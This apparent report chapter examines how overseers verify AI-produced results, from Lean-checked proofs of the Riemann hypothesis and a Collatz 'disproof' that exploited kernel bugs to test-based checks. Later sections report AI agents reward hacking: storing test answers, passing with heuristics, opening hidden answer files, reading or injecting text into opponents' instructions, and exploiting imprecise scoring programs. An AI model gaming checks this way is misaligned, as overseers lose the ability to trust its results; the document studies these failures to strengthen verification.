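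**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Lean will process a false statement without an error, because its kernel checks only proofs. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But it ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this in seconds. Other statements are harder to check because they need definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rested on more than 10,000 lines of new code, all of which can affect the statement's meaning.

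**Does the code compile?** When the code is compiled, Lean processes every file and checks the proofs in it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer where it could not delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on that machine.

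**Does the code prove that statement?** A long library could redefine a term so that the final theorem reads correctly but means something else. Lean's developers wrote a tool to catch this, described in the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*. The overseer writes a short challenge file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The tool compiles the challenge and the submitted solution in sandboxes and exports each to a plain data file. It then checks that every definition the statement depends on is identical in both files, that the solution uses only axioms the overseer permits, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof.

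A false proof might be accepted because of a bug in the kernel that checks it. To guard against this, overseers can run the exported proof through several kernels written by different people, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. The protection is weaker than multiplying the kernels' failure rates would suggest, because programmers sometimes copy one another's designs. Part of one independent kernel, lean4lean, is a translation of Lean's official kernel, and de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that the two shared a bug as a result.

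### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made public a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude's help. This was a much larger test of Buzzard's questions. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

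Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times as much code as all of Mathlib, but no paper setting out the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to have Claude write the argument out for people had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to share. He had guided Claude over many attempts, but by his own account he could not keep up with it near the end and had not mastered much of the mathematics involved, so he could not vouch for the proof from his own understanding.

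*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks Sutherland ran at MIT that day. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. To rule out tampering with Mathlib, the library the proof builds on, Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 of its files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. He then exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes and ran other kernels on it.

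| Checker | What it checked | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, run by leanchecker | Every compiled module | Accepted | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The full exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche | The full exported proof, 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations | Accepted after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads | 21:19 |
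| lean4lean | Every compiled module | Accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps | About 21:55 |

When Sutherland last updated this log, at 22:05, the official kernel and comparator were still working through the exported proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result and answered each of Buzzard's questions. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that the statement Alpöge's code proved matched Mathlib's exactly. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party kernels had all accepted the proof, working from an exported file that no hidden program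 in the source code could reach.

The proof was larger than any that people had previously run through some of these programs. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict, because the proof used a kind of definition that they did not support. Giving no verdict is a safe way to fail, since it delays the overseer but avoids a guess that could let an exploit through. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof.

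Claude helped make the proof and also helped check it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. An overseer who suspected that Claude might favour its own work should put more weight on nanoda, which Chris Bailey developed independently, and on the many people who repeated the compilation. Nothing suggests that Claude did favour its own work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

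### Why it matters who wrote the statement

Kernels can check 17 million lines of proof, but people have to judge the statement being proved. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean statement is short. In words, it is that every complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero, other than 1 and the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The statement excludes the negative even numbers because the zeta function is known to be zero there, which would make the statement false. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere.

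Other people wrote this statement before the proof existed, so they could not have shaped it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in March 2025, some 20 months before Alpöge's release. Alpöge and Claude could not have substituted an easier statement either, because comparator would have reported the difference.

The delay also gave people time to discover mistakes. If an error in the definition had produced a function that was never zero, the formal Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially true, and a system searching for a proof might well have found the trivial proof. But Loeffler and Stoll used their definitions to prove other things, including a classical theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A badly wrong definition would probably have made those proofs fail. People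 had therefore validated this part of the check against known facts before anyone relied on it for an unknown one.

An exploit would have to rely on a flaw that survived this scrutiny, or on one in the kernels or tools. Looking for the first kind takes much less reading than the proof would. The exported challenge file, including everything from Mathlib that its statements depend on, has 51,692 declarations, about 3.5% as many as the exported proof. Much of that material is itself proof that a kernel can check, and the part that determines what the statements mean is smaller still.

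Alpöge's release also proves a stronger result, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, for a family of functions related to zeta. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements about these functions, by contrast, came with the release and were not in Mathlib. The same kernels accepted the proofs, but someone still had to read the new statements closely. Two of them would be false without a strict inequality that excludes actual zeros on the line where the real part is 0.

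A statement is harder to check when it depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. Buzzard describes a proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is some evidence, because an accidental omission from the list would have made the theorem false and blocked the proof. It offers less protection against definitions that make the theorem easier to prove, which an exploit would use.

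An overseer can also lose this protection by leaving part of the statement blank. Comparator allows challenges in which the solver fills in a definition, and its documentation warns that many of them can be gamed. For instance, an overseer might try to settle the Riemann hypothesis by asking a system for a statement and a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis, hoping the statement will be "true" or "false". The system could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. Every kernel would accept this proof, but it would not show whether the hypothesis is true.

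Some Lean users had foreseen the need for fixed statements. In December 2025, Jason Rute urged members of the Lean community's forum to work out how to specify target theorems in Lean, and to test comparator thoroughly so that it would be ready when people needed it, which turned out to be eleven months later.

### Confidence and authority

On the day of the release, before the certification, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. He thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, and that developers should fix them urgently, but he saw no sign of such an exploit. Mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates and none that had them.

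That record is encouraging, but a flaw in a proof that nobody reads could go unnoticed for a long time. People had not yet run Buzzard's tests on many of the certified results, but they had run all of them on the Riemann hypothesis proof by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' "full confidence" has a better basis than Aaronson's bet did, because it rests on specific tests of this proof and doesn't require assuming that AI systems generally behave well.

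Some of the public doubt came from assuming that a proof nobody can read is also one nobody can check. The astrophysicist Angela Collier posted a parody about a 250,000-page AI proof whose author admits to not understanding it and adds that nobody else can check it. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) objects that the claim about checking is wrong. Mathematicians have traditionally established that a statement is valid by understanding why, and the purpose of a formal system is to let them establish validity without that understanding.

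Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts that separation but thinks something is lost. His essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), about OpenAI's results, appeared a week before Alpöge's release. It draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who believes nothing until compelled. Friedman regards Lean as a mechanical version of the skeptic, so a mathematician who accepts its certificate has taken no part in the dialogue. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know such a result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

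The point about knowledge is fair, and it applies to most of what mathematicians believe. Few have worked through every theorem they cite, and they rely on authors and referees for the rest. Authors and referees can be wrong too. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, one expert had been reading the draft for months, and several people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its posting.

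Lean also lets a doubter rely less on authority. Sutherland published the exported files with instructions for repeating the comparison, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Anyone who does this no longer has to take his word, or Alpöge's, for the result, but still depends on the people who wrote the kernels and those who vetted the statement. For an overseer who only needs to know whether a solution is genuine, that is much better than depending on the system that produced it. Friedman wants to see for himself why the theorem is true, and repeating the comparison does not show him that.

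## How a formally checked result can still mislead

A kernel's verdict covers only one formal proof of one formal statement, and overseers can easily read more into it. The statement may not mean what they think, or they may take the verdict as approval of a written proof that the kernel never checked. The verdict itself can also be wrong if the kernel has a bug. People ran into all of these problems in 2026.

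### The wrong statement

Some mistakes make a formal statement impossible to prove. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows zeros, so a correct kernel rejects every attempt to prove it. Repeated failure at least gives people a reason to recheck the statement.

A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and claims that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so the textbook's claim is about an undefined number. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the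 set is empty. A translation that uses this function silently sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

For more complicated definitions of this kind, no program can always tell whether the number exists. Bastounis and colleagues derive this from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The result would hold even for a program that could predict whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). So no automatic translator can handle every possible text correctly. People can still settle what a particular statement means, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis.

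AI translators have also failed on ordinary textbooks. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the code. Meta had claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the AI had proved only results already in Mathlib. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to test whether the translations were faithful.

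A formal statement can also be correct but narrower than the claim people associate with it. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. A reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily think that the kernel had checked the conjecture. The difference matters because a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers from the same release that had no Lean code.

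A statement takes longest to review when it depends on many new definitions, as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups does. The theorem is five lines long, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code from over 900 files. The definitions reviewers would need to read include those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the classification's infinite families. Mathlib doesn't define most of these groups.

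If a mistake in one of these definitions made it apply to every finite simple group, the list would be trivially complete and the kernel would accept the proof. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for proofs of known facts about each definition. For instance, they could ask for a proof that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, which would fail if the definition covered every simple group. Reviewers can use such tests without following the proof of the classification, but somebody has to choose the tests and read the results.

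### A written proof that the kernel did not check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, or stop being smooth, within a finite time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that a group of AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI published the Lean code with a 166-page manuscript.

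Bastounis and colleagues found places where the Lean code does not follow the manuscript's argument, although a reader might assume that it does. One lemma in the manuscript concerns an equation *N*φ = *F*, where *N* takes a derivative in a fixed direction and φ is the unknown. According to the manuscript, bounds on *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* + 4 imply bounds on φ and its derivatives up to order *m*. The Lean version needs bounds on derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Both arguments split *F* into waves and add up their contributions, but the Lean code uses a cruder estimate of the total, which requires one more derivative.

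Another mismatch occurs in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The manuscript bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The manuscript also relies on a published theorem at one step, where the Lean proof uses a different argument that doesn't need it.

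These gaps do not cast doubt on the theorem, because the kernel checks a formal proof against a formal statement and does not use the manuscript. If the formal statement correctly expresses the claim about fluids, the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument for it is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues show that a formal proof can be valid even though the informal argument it was meant to translate is wrong. Their example is the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

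The usual way of producing these translations encourages such changes. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Success shows that the proof's conclusion is true, but the written argument for it may still be flawed. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the problem, because somebody would then have to check that translation.

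Bastounis and colleagues say that OpenAI's manuscript needs the same peer review as any other, but they do not claim that it contains an error. How much that review matters depends on what the overseer wants from the result. Someone who only wants to know whether a flow can blow up can use the Lean proof and ignore the manuscript. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives in another proof cannot rely on the Lean code, which proves only the weaker version. Anyone who reads the manuscript to learn why flows blow up depends entirely on the part that no kernel has checked.

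Readers may meet this situation more often. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, despite extensive testing.

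On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The code had no gaps marked `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent kernel. According to De Moura's postmortem, the code exploited a bug to prove `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction in Lean's logic, so the same trick would have proved the conjecture true just as easily.

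The bug in the official kernel concerned types with parameters. "List of numbers", for example, is the type "list of" with "numbers" as its parameter. When one such type occurs inside the definition of another, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type. If the contents of the original type did not use a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it. The kernel then never checked that parameter, so it could accept a badly formed expression there.

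Nanoda did inspect that position, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a component from a structured object, nanoda failed to verify the name of the object's type. The old copy of nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and an up-to-date copy would have caught the false proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

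Two kernels can accept the same faulty proof even if they share no code, because someone who knows of a bug in each can look for a proof that exploits both. If each kernel wrongly accepted one in a million faulty proofs at random, independently of the other, both would accept about one in a trillion. But that figure doesn't apply to the Collatz code, which was not a random mistake.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, but by itself it did not protect against the Collatz bug, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Comparator was not affected by an earlier, less serious bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug worked only if a hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel, and comparator separates the two, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

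### Fixing the kernel

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's ordinary input route would have rejected the badly formed definition, so only a program could deliver it straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura calls the proposal misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions on its own.

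Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers look for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several other mistakes in the official kernel. A wider search followed in August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more flaws, exposed by AI testing, that could have let a false theorem through. The developers fixed all of these bugs and added further defensive checks.

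Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he criticises storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. Isabelle does not depend on this because its software can create theorems only through the kernel's rules. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs, which take up a lot of memory, to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and then fails when it is needed.

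Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied some counterexamples. Nanoda caught every mistake that the developers had found with Selsam's help. This is limited support for second checkers, because the mistakes were found in a deliberate search, not in proofs that anyone was relying on. A later bug let a proof extract ordinary data from something that should have served only as a proof. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, although the developers believe that lean4lean would not have. A second kernel is therefore useful but can't guarantee that a proof is sound. Strangers can also recheck stored proofs, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, a benefit that Paulson's comparison leaves out.

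Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle constructs complicated types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. He admits that this is tedious and that Isabelle has had kernel bugs too, though few. Lean's developers have since moved some way towards his view. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make kernels easier to write, and Breitner built a tool that reconstructs Lean's complicated types from five basic ones, with proofs that the copies behave as they should.

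### Kernels with a proof of their own

Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't show how many remain. For a more lasting remedy, Breitner first tried a version of nanoda that justified every step in a simpler logic based on sets. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

Con-leche, the kernel that Breitner and Claude then produced, avoids this problem because a single proof covers everything it could accept. The proof interprets Lean's expressions as sets, so a valid proof of a statement corresponds to a member of the statement's set. The set for `False` is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. If the set theory is consistent and the compiler works, the argument covers the whole program, so nobody has to anticipate particular bugs like the two the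 Collatz code exploited.

Even with the extra assurance, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would include it along with con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. A single command now checks a proof with all four and the official kernel. The main practical obstacle is size. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, some people are proposing libraries of over a billion, and de Moura says the current way of running outside kernels won't scale that far.

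Even if the kernel were perfect, bugs in the software around it could still make a false proof look valid. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. Lean's editor displayed its usual double check mark next to the result.

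Listing the axioms behind this "proof" in Lean would have revealed the problem. Besides the three standard axioms, the list included a fourth, which lets Lean accept the compiled code's output as correct. Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the overseer had permitted that axiom. The developers fixed the bug within five days.

### What people had to understand to find the flaws

People could expose the false proofs without making progress on the theorems. Gopinathan's reduced version of the Collatz code no longer mentioned the conjecture, and anyone who knew how the kernel should treat parameters could see what was wrong with it. Noticing the extra axiom in the Fermat example requires no number theory. Buzzard compared the statements in OpenAI's code with those in the papers and could tell, without working through the proofs, that some of the code fell short.

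The Navier–Stokes mismatches were harder to establish because Bastounis and colleagues had to follow both the manuscript and the Lean code. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it identified the discrepancy in just over three minutes, but they describe their own checking as delicate and very time-consuming. An overseer who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can skip comparing the manuscript with the code and check the statement, the kernel and the surrounding tools. Repairing the kernel protects every later proof it checks, but someone still has to read the statement of each new theorem.

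## Tests, simulators and laboratory experiments

A formal proof covers every case of the theorem it proves, but people can seldom state what they want from an AI system as a theorem. Instead they test the solution on a sample of cases. They run a program on some inputs, simulate a design or try a recipe in a laboratory. A pass shows only that the test detected no errors in those cases.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. One of them, the finite field Kakeya problem, asks for a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct such sets, but its score was based only on the sizes it had tested. A second AI system then proved that the construction always works, and a third translated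 the proof into Lean. Most solutions outside mathematics never get such a proof, so overseers have to judge how well results on tested cases predict results on untested ones.

### What a passed test shows

A test can miss a bad solution because it measures the wrong thing. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) recalls an early example involving GenProg, a system that repaired programs by imitating evolution. The task was to sort a list, and the test checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's program returned an empty list, which is always in order, so running the same test on more lists would not have exposed the fault.

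A test can also measure the right thing but leave out the inputs that the solution gets wrong. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction *f* of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester picks *n* of those inputs at random. The chance that the program passes every test is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Chance of passing 10 tests | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
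|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula implies that after *n* passes and no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the program is wrong on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs. It takes 300 passes to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

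The formula assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that the program has not adapted to them. An AI system that can read the tests or has learned from its scores on them violates the second assumption.

### Held-out tests in software

A held-out test restores that assumption by using inputs that the system never saw and was never rewarded for getting right. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will be wrong on almost all other inputs, so even a few held-out tests should expose it.

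Gabor and colleagues measured how well this works in EvilGenie, first posted in November 2025. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, and made cheating easy. Each AI agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could read and edit. Without telling the agent, the researchers had removed 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, to use as held-out tests. They also used a program to flag any change to the test files and asked language models to judge whether the submitted code cheated. A person reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

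The three commercial agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models from 2025. Fourteen of their solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three used heuristics, meaning shortcuts that give the right answer only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts. Three were too slow, and one missed an unusual case. An overseer who treated every failure on a held-out test as cheating would have wrongly accused these four.

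The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code used a heuristic that passed every test, visible and held-out, because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. Such a program might solve small inputs by trying every possibility and return 0 for all large ones. Heuristics are harder to catch than stored answers because they can be right on most inputs. By the formula, a program that is right on 95% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten random tests.

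The alarm for altered files gave false positives because Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test script after its correct program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up files when it finished. The language-model judges did well. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hack. However, the judges' results are based on only 12 confirmed hacks, and nobody reviewed every solution that all the methods had passed.

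The judges succeeded by reading the code and recognising tricks such as a list of stored answers. That method helps less when a solution is unlike anything a person would write. People can still use a held-out test, because they don't need to understand the program to run the test.

Held-out tests become less reliable the more often a system submits programs to them. Suppose a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If a system submits 300 different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%, even though the system never sees the tests. Test answers can also leak. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents that searched the stored history of the software they were repairing and found later versions of it. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a website that hosted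 many of the benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%.

### Planted exploits

EvilGenie needed people to decide which solutions were hacks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting the exploits themselves and having a program record every use of them. They used 21 text games, each with a simulated file system that the agent could explore. In some games, a hidden file held the answer. In others, the agent could read source code with a deliberate bug, such as one that let a large disk sit on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In two-player games, the agent could find its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent read.

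On average across 12 models, agents used an exploit at least once in 17.2% of three-game series. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one type of exploit did not predict a low rate for another. GLM-5.1 opened the hidden answer in 10% of series but read its opponent's instructions in 60%. In most comparisons, agents cheated more as the games became harder, which fits the earlier point that exploits make up a larger share of successes on hard problems. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero.

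These environments help an overseer estimate how often a system takes an exploit when one is available. They can't show whether a particular alien solution is an exploit, because they detect only the flaws that their designers planted. Roth and colleagues point out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak agent may trigger a bug by accident.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that reviewers of AI-run research miss exploits most often when the finished product looks much the same whether or not the system cheated.

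### Tests that reject correct work

Testers often write tests with one solution in mind, and these tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. Alien solutions are especially at risk, since the tests may favour the way a person would have done the job.

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark cited earlier for tests that accept wrong patches, also has this problem. Each task and its tests come from the same repair that people made to public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

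In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that did not matter. One task was to write a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, the name that the original programmer had chosen, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. For example, one original repair fixed three faults and its tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

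These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of all 500. As models solve more of the sound tasks, the flawed ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved. When an overseer looks only at a very capable system's failures, most of them may therefore be caused by faulty tests.

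Passing a flawed task can be a warning that the model relied on information the task did not provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A good programmer without this knowledge would probably have failed the test.

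OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair. The best models had scored 80.3%. By OpenAI's more cautious count, 27.4% of the tasks are broken and 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the total.

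Expert-written answer keys have similar faults. The research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains hundreds of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had checked the flags, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Not all of these errors necessarily caused correct answers to be marked wrong, but some faults did. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, five versions of OpenAI's models had received no credit for a correct answer to one problem because its grader was faulty.

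Tests that reject correct solutions can also lead to exploits. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that if developers train a system on a problem with a wrong answer key, only cheating earns a reward. The essay is openly speculative about what happens inside AI companies, but results from EvilGenie fit its argument. Nine EvilGenie problems had tests that contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. The three commercial agents stored the expected answers in 9 of 27 attempts on these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts on the others. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only nine such problems, but the gap is large.

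### Searching against a score

The exploits so far mostly involve tests that a program passes or fails. A search that tries to maximize a numerical score is more likely to find flaws in the check.

AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model writes variations on the best of them, a second program scores the results, and the cycle repeats. For most of its mathematical problems, the programs search for an object, such as an arrangement of points, and each program's score is the quality of the best object it finds. People often can't interpret these programs, but they can check the object directly.

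An AI system can exploit a scoring program that is only approximately right, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes did. For instance, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the scoring program tests it only at certain points. If those points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at each of them, even though it is negative everywhere else.

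Terence Tao, who co-wrote that paper, described another case on his blog. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Because computers usually round numbers, the scoring program accepted distances that were very nearly equal. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other point practically equal. The exploit was easy to see in the answer because the corners were clustered in a few spots. To prevent this, Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or tracking the largest possible rounding error and scoring the solution on the worst case.

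*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve on other problems. The mathematician still has to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpret what the search finds, and prove that it holds in general.

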